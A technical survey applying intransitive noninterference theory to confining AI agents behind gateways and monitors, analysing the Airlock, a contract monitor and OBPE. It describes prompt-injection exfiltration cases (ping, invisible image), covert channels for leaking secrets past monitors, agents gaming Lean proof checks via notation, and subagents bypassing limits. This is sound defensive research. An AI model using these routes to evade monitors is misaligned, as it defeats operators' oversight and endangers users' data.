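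Eggert and van der Meyden also depart from the 2012 definition in how they judge a downgrader, D. H always has an arrow to D, but D may release material to L only until H acts. L observes 1 after the trace d and 0 after hd. This machine is insecure under the 2012 definition because deleting h from hd leaves d, which changes what L observes. Eggert and van der Meyden accept the machine because D could always know that H had not yet acted, and D had permission to tell L.

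Their paper also extends Rushby's work on permissions, which assumed a fixed permission table, to tables that change. It treats the list of objects that a domain u may observe as an object itself, which u can always read. Changing u's access therefore counts as writing to an object that u observes, and the policy must allow it. A domain may give others access only to objects that it can observe itself, and whenever u may alter an object that v may observe, the arrow u → v must exist. With some further conditions on how the table changes, these rules guarantee security on both readings.

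### Splitting a component into parts

Designers often begin with a policy diagram of a few large components and later divide these into parts. Van der Meyden proves that a machine that is secure for the detailed policy is also secure for the original one if each part can be mapped to a parent component under two conditions. Every original component must have at least one part, and if one part has an arrow to another, their parents must be the same or have an arrow in the same direction. The theorem holds for each of the five definitions of security.

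To compare the two, the theorem treats a parent as all its parts combined, so the parent performs all their actions and observes everything any of them observes. Suppose the original policy is A → B → C, and a designer splits A into A1 and A2.

| Arrow in the detailed policy | Arrow between parents | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| A1 → B | A → B | yes |
| A2 → B | A → B | yes |
| A1 → A2 | A → A | yes |
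| B → C | B → C | yes |
| A2 → C | A → C | no |

With the first four arrows, A1 can pass information to A2 in the trace a1 a2, but C's record is still empty. After a1 a2 b, information about both actions may reach C, because it could already have reached B. Relabelling both actions as A's doesn't change this, so A still reaches C only through B. The fifth arrow would let a2 into C's record without any action by B.

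The proof is easiest to follow with Rushby's unwinding conditions. Let two states look the same to A if they look the same to both A1 and A2. Output consistency carries over because states that look the same to A also look the same to whichever of its parts acts. Local respect carries over because if a parent has no arrow to A, none of its parts has an arrow to A1 or A2. For weak step consistency, two states that look the same to the acting parent also look the same to the part that acts, so the original condition applies to A1 and A2 in turn.

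The split removes no behaviour, so the refinement paradox does not arise. The machine keeps the same states, actions and observations, and only their assignment to domains changes. Pooling also means that the theorem covers collusion between parts of one parent. If C consists of C1 and C2, combining their information reveals nothing that was unavailable to C.

The converse of the theorem is false. Suppose D, the downgrader in H → D → L, consists of a reviewer D1 and a clerk D2, with H → D1 → D2 → L. D1 sees H's document, but D2 releases it before D1 has done anything. This machine can be TO-secure for the original policy, because D as a whole saw the document and then released it. It isn't even IP-secure for the detailed policy, though, because the document reached L without any action by D1. A security proof that treats D as a single component therefore doesn't show that D1 reviewed the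 document.

Van der Meyden's example divides H into two users and a database, and L into two users. He then refines the design into a permission table, in which D has separate input buffers for messages from H and from L. A component that sends D a message can then read the buffer to check that the message arrived. If H and L shared one buffer, L would see H's messages, and H could signal to L without going through D.

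The mapping also fixes the set of components in advance. A designer can allow for a later component by including it from the start with no arrows, then using a changing policy to add arrows later. But this gives no obvious limit for a component that can create others as it runs, such as an AI subagent.

### Showing the intermediary less

Another common change is to reduce what a component sees, for privacy or to save money. A system that is P-, IP- or TA-secure stays so after this change, because the records used in these definitions contain only actions. Removing something from a display therefore can't make two different records equal, and it can't help an observer tell two runs apart.

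TO- and ITO-security compute the record from what the sender has seen, so when D's display shows less, L is allowed to learn less. This is why the honest downgrader stopped satisfying either definition once D's display was broken.

According to van der Meyden, a reduction is also safe for these two if each domain's new view still distinguishes every pair of histories that its old view distinguished. For example, D's software could stop repeating a document it has already shown in full, but it could not replace the document with a note that one had arrived.

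## Stating that a subagent may act only through a sanctioned interface

A policy for an AI subagent needs three domains: the subagent A, its gateway G and the world W. W covers every outside system the designer wants to protect, such as bank accounts, mailboxes and public websites. W's observations are the states of these systems, and its actions are events that start in them, such as a reply to an email. The policy has the arrows A → G, G → W and W → A, but not A → W.

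The arrow W → A lets A receive information from outside, but A still has to ask G to fetch it, because requesting a web page affects the server and the address can carry data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes an attack on the ChatGPT app for macOS in which planted instructions made the app load an invisible image whose web address contained the user's data.

As written, the policy also stops G from notifying A directly that it has refused a request. A designer can add G → A to allow this, and W → G if G needs information from W. Neither arrow lets A bypass G, because every path from A to W still goes through G.

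Clearances cannot express this policy. Its three arrows form a cycle, as in the downgrading policy with an upward arrow, so making it transitive would give A, G and W the same clearance. The subagent could then act on the world as freely as the gateway can.

Any two of the three domains have an arrow between them in at least one direction, so IP-security and TA-security are equivalent here, and an engineer can use the faster check for IP-security. The two properties differ again if two subagents have separate gateways, as in the example with two downgraders.

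### No assumptions about the model inside A

The definitions cover all traces, and any domain may perform any of its actions at any time. A proof therefore holds for every sequence of requests that A could make, whether a well-behaved model or an attacker chooses the requests. The machine does not include the model's weights, prompt or goals.

Restricting a subagent to a sanctioned interface is attractive mainly because it doesn't require predicting what the language model will do, which nobody can do reliably in every situation. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also recommends treating the model as untrusted, without assuming or ruling out that it has bad goals or a hidden backdoor. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) uses conditions on single steps, as Rushby did, and notes that they "do not require knowing how the agent chooses its requests or proofs".

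A permission table shows what an engineer would check instead:

| Object | Who may alter it | Who may observe it |
|---|---|---|
| A's working files | A | A |
| Request queue | A, G | G |
| Outside systems | G, W | W |
| Results for A | W, A | A |

The table fits the policy. In particular, W may observe nothing that A may alter. If the system also satisfies the three assumptions about reading and writing in van der Meyden's version, it is TA-secure. Checking those assumptions requires examining the sandbox and the operating system, but not the model.

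### One run or two

People often state the requirement as "the gateway performs every external action", which is a claim about single runs. "The world depends on subagent A only through gateway G" is a different claim, and testing it requires comparing runs.

Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, gave this distinction its usual form. A trace property is a set of runs, and a system satisfies it if all the system's runs are in the set. Access control is an example, because one can check each run separately for an operation the user had no right to perform. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of runs, and a system satisfies it if the set of all the system's runs is one of those sets. A limit on the average response time over all runs is a hyperproperty, because whether one slow run is acceptable depends on the others. Noninterference is also a hyperproperty, because it compares what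 W observes in different runs.

The shared disk shows how one of the two claims can hold while the other fails. Suppose A's working files share a disk with those of an outside service that is part of W. A's action a fills the disk, and the service's action w is an attempt to save a file.

| Trace | Outside changes that A makes directly | W observes |
|---|---|---|
| w | none | file saved |
| aw | none | disk full |

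G never acts in either run, so ipurge deletes a from aw, leaving w. W observes different things after aw and w, so the world depends on A without any action by G. This violation does not appear in a log of external actions, because W's observation changes only when W acts.

The claim about dependence is the stronger of the two. If a trace ends with an action by A, ipurge for W deletes that action. IP-security therefore requires W to observe the same thing with or without the action, so A can never directly change what W observes. The disk example shows that the converse is false.

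Schneider (2000) proved in *Enforceable Security Policies* that this difference limits what a monitor can do. A monitor watches one run and stops the run before it breaks a rule. It can enforce only safety properties, which are trace properties whose violations occur within finitely many steps and cannot be undone by later steps. Ray (2026) finds the same limit in *What Can Be Enforced?* for gates that allow, block or replace an AI agent's tool calls before they take effect. A monitor can enforce "A performs no external action" but not noninterference itself, because noninterference compares two runs and the monitor observes only one.

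However, Schneider notes that a monitor can enforce a stricter rule that implies noninterference. The permission table is such a rule. A monitor can stop A from writing to anything W may observe, and the theorem about permissions then establishes the claim about pairs of runs. In the disk example, W observes the amount of free space, so the rule forbids A from using the shared disk at all, even for harmless uses such as saving a file too small to matter.

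*Kairos* (2026), a monitoring system for AI agents, guarantees that in any single run, every effect leaving an agent's isolated environment passes through its monitor, regardless of how the agent behaves. It also assumes that the monitored channels are the only ones to the outside. A noninterference proof would have to establish that assumption, which contains most of the claim that the outside depends on the agent only through the monitor.

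Because the machine is deterministic, two finite runs are enough to show that W depends on A in a forbidden way. Clarkson and Schneider call a hyperproperty of this kind 2-safety. They prove that a system satisfies it exactly when two copies of the system, run side by side as one machine, satisfy a related safety property. Engineers can therefore verify a claim about pairs of runs with methods for single runs, but they must do this before deployment, with a model of the whole system.

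Comparing runs also matters for rules about content, even if everything goes through G. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that may tell others when its user is free, but not why the user is busy. Suppose the same slots are free in two versions of a week, but only one version includes a confidential interview. If the assistant offers Tuesday in one version and Thursday in the other, neither run looks wrong by itself because both slots are free, and only comparing the runs shows that the offer depends on the interview.

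Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm cannot detect any leak of this kind, however it makes its decisions, because a run compared only with itself shows no difference and so is compliant on its own. The monitor could block every message once the assistant has read why the user is busy, but it would then block honest offers too. In their tests, nine language models approved such a leak almost every time when they judged each action separately, but flagged it when they saw both runs. Comparing runs is less conclusive when the agent makes some choices at random, because two offers may differ by chance. A monitor would then need many samples and have only statistical evidence.

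### Requests after and before an approval

The order of requests and approvals determines what the definitions allow. Let a be a request by A, and let g be an approval by G that carries out any waiting requests. In the trace ga, the request comes after the approval. Since A has no arrow to W and G does not act again, ipurge deletes a, so W must observe the same thing after ga as after g. W's record for TA-security is (ε, ε, g) in both cases, and all five definitions require the late request to have no effect on what W observes.

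This rules out some convenient designs, such as having G approve a task by giving A a password for an outside service. A could then use the password to change W without any further action by G, which no definition allows. G must instead make each call to the service itself.

A similar problem arises if G approves a script, A then edits it, and an outside scheduler runs the edited version. If w is the scheduler's action, the trace is gaw and its ipurge for W is gw, so the edit must not affect what W observes. G can ensure this by keeping its own copy of the approved script and giving the scheduler only that copy.

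Now suppose A makes two requests, a1 and a2, and G then approves only the first. In the trace a1 a2 g, ipurge keeps all three actions, because G acts after both requests. For TA-security, write p for (ε, ε, a1). W's record is then

ta_W(a1 a2 g) = (ε, (p, p, a2), g),

whereas after a1 g it is (ε, p, g). The records differ, so W may observe different things. A faulty gateway that carries out both requests when it should carry out only the first can therefore be both IP-secure and TA-secure.

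As with the broken guard, naming the action "approve the first request only" would not help. W may even depend on a request that G has just refused.

TO-security limits W to what G has observed, so the result depends on what G's screen shows. Suppose the screen starts out empty.

| Screen shows | G's view after a1 | G's view after a1 a2 | May W depend on a2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| oldest waiting request | empty, a1 | empty, a1 | no |
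| all waiting requests | empty, a1 | empty, a1, both | yes |
| nothing | empty | empty | no, and not on a1 either |

In the first row, W has the same record after a1 g and a1 a2 g, so a gateway that also carries out a2 is not TO-secure. In the second row, the same faulty gateway is TO-secure because G saw both requests, even though G approved only one. TO-security limits W to what G has seen, which may include requests that G has not approved.

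The last row matters for a gateway made of ordinary code with no screen. If the model gives G no observations, the gateway violates TO-security as soon as it forwards anything, so the designer would have to define G's observations as whatever the code reads. No program can decide TO-security for every finite machine, so the designer may also need a proof for this particular gateway.

A filter on the arrow G → W can express the approval itself. If the filter returns only the text of the approved request, W's record is the same after a1 g as after a1 a2 g, so carrying out a2 violates the policy.

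P-security could also express this policy if each of G's actions contained the complete message. But the proof would then not cover G's own program, as with the encryption device.

### Judgment, persuasion and stop commands

None of the five definitions requires G to make good decisions, just as none requires the encryption device to encrypt. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) makes the same distinction for a gateway that limits what subagents may do with delegated authority. The design restricts which powers an agent can use and in what combinations, "not whether a single authorized action is the right one".

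The policy also doesn't stop A from persuading G. The arrow A → G lets A affect G in any way, including by giving a false reason for a request. If a language model makes G's decisions, A may find wording that causes it to misjudge a request. Removing the arrow would prevent this, but A could then make no requests to G at all.

Replacing the language model with a human approver leaves the same route open, because the approver has to see A's request to judge it, and A can influence the approver through what it asks for and how it describes it. But a design can stop A from forging the approval. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) allows only an authorised approver to decide, over a trusted channel that the agent can neither read nor forge.

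Finally, no policy of this kind can guarantee that a stop command reaches A. Each definition requires a domain to observe the same thing after certain pairs of traces. A machine in which no domain's observation ever changes satisfies this requirement for every policy, yet it never delivers anything. It is even TO-secure, because TO-security sets a minimum for what a sender observes only if the receiver learns something.

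Suppose an operator O has a stop button for A. The arrow O → A permits the command to reach A, but a machine that ignores the button also satisfies the policy. The designer has to require delivery separately, and that requirement applies to each run individually. "Every stop command eventually reaches A" has the same form as Clarkson and Schneider's example of guaranteed service, in which every request eventually gets a response. No finite run violates the stop requirement, because the command could still arrive later, so a monitor cannot enforce it. Adding a deadline turns it into a safety property, because nothing later in a run can undo a missed deadline. Schneider makes the same point about maximum waiting times for access to a shared resource.

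Even if the command arrives, A may not obey it. The machine lets A perform any action at any time, so relying on A to stop would bring back the assumption about the model that the policy was meant to avoid. It is safer to send the command to G as well, with an arrow O → G. Ray lists "after the user revokes access, send nothing further" among the rules that a gate can enforce. If G refuses every request after the command, A can no longer affect W, although it may keep running and making requests.

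### What the model has to include

A proof about A, G and W applies to a real agent only if the model includes every action by which A can affect anything, and every effect of each action. It is easy to leave one out. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a coding agent that could run the network command "ping" without human approval. Instructions hidden in a file made the agent read secret keys and include them in the address it pinged. Looking up that address sent the keys to the attacker. If a model had assumed that "ping" has no effect on W, it would have omitted this route, and even a correct proof about that model would not have applied to the real agent.

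Designers also often leave shared services out of the model. The same paper describes agents that had no direct internet connection but reached the internet through a service for downloading software packages, which could make outside requests on their behalf. A model that omits the service also omits this route. Adding the service as a separate domain, with an arrow from A and another to W, lets the designer see that it acts as a second intermediary.

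The model must also assign each action to the right domain. Suppose A obtains G's password and uses it to call an outside service. Let x be this call, which changes what W observes.

| Domain to which the model assigns x | ipurge for W | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | no actions | W observes a forbidden change |
| G | x | no violation |

The real system behaves the same way in both rows. An engineer who assigns actions according to the password would accept the system, because the call appears to come from G. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* therefore relies on a trusted platform to attach the agent's identity to each call, separately from anything the agent writes. When one agent calls on another, this protection covers the resulting call only if the platform identifies which agent made that call.

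People and outside companies need a domain too. If the user who reads A's answers belongs to W, every answer must go through G. If the user is a separate domain, with an arrow from A and an arrow to W, A may affect the world by convincing the user to act. *Kairos* treats the connection to the company that runs the model as internal to the agent and assumes the company does not cooperate with the attacker. Subagents that A creates can count as parts of A under van der Meyden's refinement theorem, provided the design includes them from the start and gives them no arrow to W. A design that adds arrows later needs a policy that can change, like those of Eggert and van der Meyden.

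A's instructions and stored memories may be part of the initial state, which IP-security doesn't protect, just as it doesn't protect the smart card's key. To protect them, the designer needs von Oheimb's noninfluence instead.

Finally, the machine counts actions but doesn't measure how long they take. If A and an outside service share a processor, A can slow the service down with a long calculation. W could learn something from the delay, but no observation in the model shows the delay. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* explicitly excludes leaks through timing and shared processor caches.

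A can also send a signal through G by choosing when to make a harmless request. This would not violate the policy even if the model included time, because the policy allows A to influence W through G. To limit such signals, G's local policy could require G to release approved requests only at fixed times. A could still signal by choosing which release to use, but not through finer differences in timing.

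## What proofs about current AI agent systems establish

Three systems from 2026 place a trusted program, which serves as the gateway G, between an AI agent and the outside world. Their theorems hold however the agent's model behaves. None of the theorems establishes IP-security or TA-security, but each establishes part of "A affects W only through G" and assumes another part.

### A proof with every request

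*Proof-Carrying Contracts*, from October 2026, describes a gateway called the Airlock, which runs an agent's tool call only if the agent supplies a proof that the call complies with an agreed contract. In its example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights and obtain a visa. The agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, send the passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. It first tries to book an unrated hotel that pays the agency a commission. Later, an email with planted instructions leads it to try sending the passport to another address. Both calls fail because the agent would have to prove false statements, so the Airlock doesn't need to detect the conflict of interest or the attack.

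The Airlock writes these statements itself. Each tool comes with a model of its effects, a relation D(i, s, s′) that holds if a call with input i, starting in state s, may pass through state s′. Let C(s) mean that s satisfies the contract's clauses. A call is admissible in s if

- D(i, s, s′) holds for at least one s′, and
- C(s′) holds for every s′ with D(i, s, s′).

The agent sees only part of the state, so it must prove that the call is admissible in every state that satisfies C and matches what the agent sees. The first condition is necessary because a call outside the tool's model has no s′ and would otherwise satisfy the second condition automatically. The state may change while the agent looks for a proof, so the proof must also cover a stated number of steps by the Airlock during that time.

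Proving each call safe separately allows more calls than a fixed rule would. A rule that caps each night at 600 euros keeps the total for a three-night stay below 2,000, but it rejects a first night at 900 euros followed by two at 500, which total 1,900. The agent can prove that each of those bookings is safe.

Under the main theorem, the clauses hold at every instant from the start of the contract until it closes, for every agent and every sequence of requests. The theorem is about single runs, because a clause can refer to the current state and any history recorded in it but cannot compare the run with another one. It therefore limits what the agent does, but not what its choices reveal. In the example, the passport's contents never reach the agent. If the agent had read them, it could signal a digit to anyone who sees the bookings by choosing among the permitted hotels, and every clause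 would still hold.

### Taking the agent out of the run

Noninterference comes in because of the tool models. D has to cover everything that can happen during a call, including anything the agent does in the meantime by another route. Engineers would need either a different model for each agent or one model broad enough for all of them. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* avoids this by assuming that the agent is isolated:

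- the agent acts on the system only through calls that the Airlock selects from its requests, and nothing else it does changes the world, the recorded state or a running tool;
- a running tool receives nothing from the agent except the call's input, which cannot change once the call has started;
- what happens to the world and the state during the call does not depend on the agent's computation.

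Engineers can study each tool in *reference executions*, where the tool runs with the same input while none of the agent's processes run. The paper proves that anything that can happen during a call with an agent present can also happen in a reference execution. A tool model that covers the reference executions therefore covers calls with any agent present.

An appendix proves this one step at a time, using the unwinding method of Goguen and Meseguer and of Rushby. It divides the system into the world, the recorded state, the running tool, the host (which includes the Airlock's own program) and the agent. The world, the state and the tool form the protected part. The proof needs two conditions:

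1. A step by the agent leaves the protected part unchanged.
2. Take two situations with the same protected part. If a step by the tool, the host or the environment changes the protected part in one of them, some sequence of steps without the agent must be able to produce the same result in the other.

The first condition is Rushby's local respect, for a policy with no arrow from the agent to the protected part. The second is a version of step consistency for nondeterministic systems, so it requires only that a matching outcome be possible. The proof follows the actual run and builds a reference run beside it. For a hotel booking, the two might look like this:

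| Actual run | Reference run |
|---|---|
| the tool sends the booking | the tool sends the booking |
| the agent drafts its next proof | nothing happens |
| the agent submits a new request | nothing happens |
| the hotel confirms | the hotel confirms |
| the tool records the confirmation | the tool records the confirmation |

After every row, the protected part is the same in both runs. The first condition covers the agent's steps, and the second provides a match for every other step. Rushby's induction used the same approach for the actions that ipurge deletes.

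The second condition corresponds to ordinary step consistency. The weak form that Rushby introduced for intransitive policies also requires the two situations to look the same to whichever component acts, and this condition doesn't. During a call, the agent may not affect the protected part at all, even through the Airlock, so a request waiting in the queue may not influence a tool that is already running. The agent can influence the protected part only when the Airlock accepts a request and starts a call. In effect, the paper divides the run at the points where the gateway acts and proves ordinary noninterference between those points. This is close to the early intuition, restated by Mullins, that high-level actions have no effect after the last downgrading action.

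*Proof-Carrying Contracts* does not state a theorem about intransitive noninterference, which would have to combine these pieces and compare whole runs. The first part of its isolation assumption is that the agent acts only through calls the Airlock selects. The intransitive policy is therefore a premise of the paper's guarantees. The two step conditions make this premise more concrete, because an engineer could try to prove them for a particular sandbox.

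Like the possibility-based definitions of Engelhardt and colleagues, the result covers only what can happen, not how likely it is. That is enough for the contract's clauses, which must hold after every possible outcome, but it is not enough to guarantee secrecy.

### What goes wrong without isolation

Another appendix examines what happens if an agent can bypass the Airlock. Suppose the agent has committed 900 of the 2,000 euros and, while a call is running, uses a payment card directly to spend another 1,500. Actual spending is now 2,400 euros. What fails depends on the Airlock's ledger and how the parties interpret it.

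| Ledger after the direct payment | What fails |
|---|---|
| still shows 900 | the ledger no longer describes the account |
| shows 2,400, which the tool's model left out | the proof did not cover everything that could happen |
| shows 2,400, which the tool's model included | the call was never admissible, so no valid proof of it exists |
| shows 900, which the parties accept as a valid description of the account | keeping to the clauses no longer keeps spending within the budget |

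A designer could widen the tool models to include direct payments, but this would only move the system from the second row to the third. The Airlock would then have to reject every call during which such a payment is possible. If its own control routine could still keep the contract, the system would be safe but useless. If the agent could also pay directly while that routine was running, the routine could not meet its conditions either. Widening the models doesn't help in the first row, because the ledger there never changes. The practical solution is to keep the payment card away from the agent.

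Isolation is sufficient for the guarantees but not always necessary, since an agent may have direct access to a service if the tool models cover everything it could do there and the clauses still hold. Isolation also does not restrain other parties. For payments, *Proof-Carrying Contracts* proves that actual charges stay within the budget if each charge is within the limit of its payment instruction and each limit is within the amount the ledger has reserved. The Airlock can ensure the second condition by recording an instruction before sending it. The first condition depends on the payment provider, whose software the parties do not write or control.

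### What the Lean proof covers

The system uses Lean, a language for writing proofs that a small program can check. During a run, Lean's checker examines the proof that accompanies each call. The theory behind the system also has a Lean version, with formal definitions and checked proofs, but the paper leaves the list of covered theorems to the documentation in its code repository. Both uses have to assume isolation, because Lean can check that the guarantees follow from isolation but cannot inspect a sandbox to see whether the agent has another way out.

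The checks during a run also depend on the proof being of the right statement. Lean lets users define notation, so an agent could submit a definition that turns the required statement into "True" and then give a valid proof of that. According to *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, agents have already exploited changes of notation in another system that accepts Lean proofs. The Airlock therefore has to build the statement directly in the checker's language, where the agent's notation has no effect.

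The paper reports no tests with agents. It leaves open whether agents can find the proofs in time and at a reasonable cost, and whether people can write contracts that capture what they want. It proposes measuring all of this, and counting rejected calls along with violations so a gateway that blocks everything does not look successful.

### Checking each event against a contract

David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026), in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, prove a simpler theorem about a monitor and have checked it in Lean. They consider agents that test websites for security flaws. These agents need to attack the client's systems but must leave everyone else's alone. In their example, the agent may send up to 10,000 requests to subdomains of example.com, using only GET and HEAD, which normally retrieve information without changing anything. It may not touch local files or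 start programs, and it may send reports only to the operator's dashboard.

The monitor treats each attempted effect as an event. It allows an event only if the target is in scope, the contract allows that kind of effect and does not specifically forbid it, the budget covers it, and any declared disclosure goes to an approved destination. The theorem is that for every finite sequence of proposed events, the events the monitor allows satisfy the contract. The proof is a short induction, because a rejected event adds nothing to the record and an accepted one has passed all the checks against the record so far.

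The theorem makes no assumption about the agent. If a web page contains hidden instructions to send the findings to an attacker's site and the agent obeys, the monitor rejects the request because the site is out of scope. The monitor also rejects the request if a permitted page redirects the agent to another company's domain.

However, the theorem is about a list of events, so applying it to a real computer requires an assumption. David and colleagues assume that every relevant effect appears as a correctly described event, and that the monitor observes the event before it takes place and can stop it. The Lean proof does not establish this Effect Observability Assumption, so whoever deploys the system must ensure that it holds. It can fail even if the monitor observes all the traffic. For example, a monitor in the operating system's kernel can detect a connection to an approved server, but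 encryption hides whether the request uses GET or the forbidden method POST. To enforce the contract's ban on POST, the monitor must read requests before encryption, for instance in a web proxy.

No program can inspect every dynamic tool before an operator approves it and decide whether the tool will ever attempt a forbidden effect. A tool could run an arbitrary computation and attempt the effect only if the computation ends, so a program that decided every case would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. David and colleagues therefore recommend confining new tools to a sandbox whose only exits lead through the monitor.

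Satisfying the contract is again a property of single runs, so it guarantees little about secrecy. Suppose the agent has learned a password, and an attacker controls the website under test and can read its traffic. The agent can send a GET request for each 1 in the password's binary form and a HEAD request for each 0. The contract permits all of these requests, so the agent can send up to 10,000 bits this way. It could also put the whole password in the path of a single web address, because the event description omits the path. David and colleagues exclude the content and timing of permitted requests from their guarantee.

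A stricter contract could reduce this leak, but a model that knows a secret can still send part of it through any visible choice the gateway leaves it. To guarantee that nothing leaks, a designer must either ensure that the model's choices do not depend on the secret or let the gateway make those choices. The surest way to do the first is to keep the secret from reaching the model.

### Filtering what reaches the agent

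*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (August 2026) takes this approach. An agent using an employee's credential can often read far more than its task requires. The paper's system, Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement (OBPE), sits between the agent and the company's records. The data's owner sets the maximum access for all agents, and a second policy may narrow it for a particular agent. OBPE can refuse a call, hold it for approval or narrow the query. It can also remove records and fields from the answer before the model reads it.

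The paper proves three results about how the policies combine. The order of the rules does not affect the decision, adding a restriction never permits more, and an agent's own policy never allows anything the owner's policy withholds. These are written proofs about a model, and the developers test whether the released code behaves like it. The results assume that every call and answer passes through OBPE and that the agent cannot change the identity under which it acts.

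None of this is a noninterference theorem, and the paper explicitly makes no general claim of that kind. Removing a field guarantees only that its value is missing from one response. The value may still influence something else the agent sees. For example, if OBPE hides salaries but an agent can ask for employees in a certain post who earn more than 50,000 euros, and only one person holds that post, the answer reveals whether that person earns more than 50,000 euros.

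| Hidden salary | Salary field in the answer | Number of records returned |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | removed | 0 |
| 60,000 | removed | 1 |

Each answer complies with the rule that removes salaries, but comparing the two rows shows that the number of records depends on the salary. The agent could find one salary among 1,024 possibilities by changing the threshold over ten questions.

The policy here lets the records influence the agent through OBPE. The leaked count takes that route, so IP-security and TA-security both allow it. A labelled arrow of the kind that Chong and van der Meyden proposed could forbid the leak by requiring that, if the filter's output is the same for both salaries, the agent observes the same thing in both cases, including the count.

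OBPE's developers tested it on 71 tasks in simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, two systems that businesses use to track work and requests. They ran 3,621 trials with four models and several configurations. In 20 of the tasks, the attacker adapted to the agent's responses. The developers mainly compared agents given only written instructions to protect data with agents that also had OBPE.

| Result | Instructions only | With OBPE |
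|---|---|---|
| Protected data reached the agent or its answer, or a forbidden action took effect | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Agent fulfilled the request, whether or not it did so safely | 79.1% | 60.9% |

The second row overstates the loss from using OBPE, because some of the successes without it involved a leak. In an analysis that gave equal weight to each group of related tasks, the share of trials that were both useful and safe rose by 21.8 percentage points with OBPE (95% confidence interval 9.5 to 35.2). When a second language model judged the trials, the gain was 19.1 points.

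Some leaks remained. In four trials, the agent reconstructed an exact protected value from other information and included it in its final answer, although the value itself had never reached the agent. In another trial, the agent inferred something hidden from the number of filtered records, as in the salary example. A noninterference proof would have to exclude these cases, even though they are rare.

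OBPE also depends on a description of each tool's output. It can remove a salary field only if someone has described which part of the output is the salary. The paper cites a 2026 survey of 1,856 tools on 100 popular servers, in which only 234, about one in eight, came with a description of their output. For the rest, someone would have to write a description and keep it up to date.

### When an agent has helpers

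A gateway should still work when an agent hands part of its task to another agent. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* covers a single acting agent and leaves subcontracts and agents that share resources to a second paper. However, its isolation assumption counts every process the agent starts as part of the agent, so the proof already covers a subagent in the same sandbox, as long as the subagent has no tool access of its own.

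In the system of David and colleagues, each event identifies the agent that caused it, but the budget counts every event on the record. An agent that starts ten subagents still has only 10,000 requests in total if all of them share one monitor. Two subagents with separate monitors and copies of the same contract could make 20,000 requests between them, although each would satisfy its own contract.

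David and colleagues also prove that a system stays within its contract as its structure changes, if every change, such as starting a subagent, leaves the monitor in control of all effects. They call this part of their work "assumption plumbing, not a standalone adaptation guarantee". A designer would still have to show that no new subagent receives a network connection or credential that lets it bypass the monitor.

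OBPE applies the policy of whichever agent makes a call, but it does not control messages between agents. An agent that may not read a record could ask another agent with broader access to read it and pass the contents on. OBPE would correctly approve the second agent's call. In a policy graph, the arrow between the two agents is missing. Once the designer draws it, the graph shows that the first agent has a path to the record that avoids its own restrictions.

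### Whether a bypass exists

The guarantees differ in strength and subject, but each relies on the same kind of assumption.

| Gateway | What the theorem establishes | Form of proof | Assumption that rules out a bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airlock | the clauses hold at every instant, for every agent | written, with a Lean version of the theory | isolation of the agent |
| David and colleagues' monitor | the events it lets through satisfy the contract | Lean | every relevant effect reaches the monitor first |
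| OBPE | further restrictions never permit more | written, with tests of the code | every call and answer passes through OBPE |

A proof of intransitive noninterference would have to establish what the last column lists. The Airlock comes closest to such a proof because its assumption is precise enough to break into conditions on single steps. Developers of separation kernels have proved similar conditions for real code, so running the Airlock on a verified kernel could perhaps replace part of the assumption with a proof. The kernel proof would not cover everything, because the sandbox may need a connection to the company that runs the agent's model, and that company would then receive whatever the agent sees. If the contract doesn't allow this, the designer has to run the model inside the protected environment or find another way to keep the data confidential.

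*Proof-Carrying Contracts* concludes that engineers need to justify isolation only once for a given system, before anyone chooses an agent. The argument still holds if a company replaces the model, changes its prompt or discovers that an attacker has taken it over, whereas an approach that depends on the model's good behaviour would require a new evaluation each time. But the argument depends on the tools, the host and the outside services, so adding a tool or changing who can use a payment account may require engineers to justify isolation again.

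Most of the risk probably comes from the parts of the environment that the proofs don't cover. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* cites a study of formally verified distributed systems that traced failures to the systems' specifications and to their interactions with unverified components. The agents that leaked data through "ping" and reached the internet through a package service also used ordinary parts of their environment that nobody had treated as exits.

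A theorem that covers every agent still applies as models become more capable, but only if its assumptions are true. An assumption may be false because it overlooks a connection in the environment. A weak agent may never find that connection, so the error can go unnoticed for years. A more capable agent is more likely to find it, and the theorem then offers no protection. Checking the environment for such connections therefore becomes more important as models improve.

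*Proof-Carrying Contracts* suggests that the parties record, for each assumption, whether they have a proof, who is responsible for keeping the assumption true, what tests or monitoring reduce the risk, and which risks they accept. For instance, the payment provider could be responsible for enforcing spending limits while the Airlock's operator monitors the charges. The operator would also be responsible for isolation, at least until someone proves the two step conditions for the sandbox in use.
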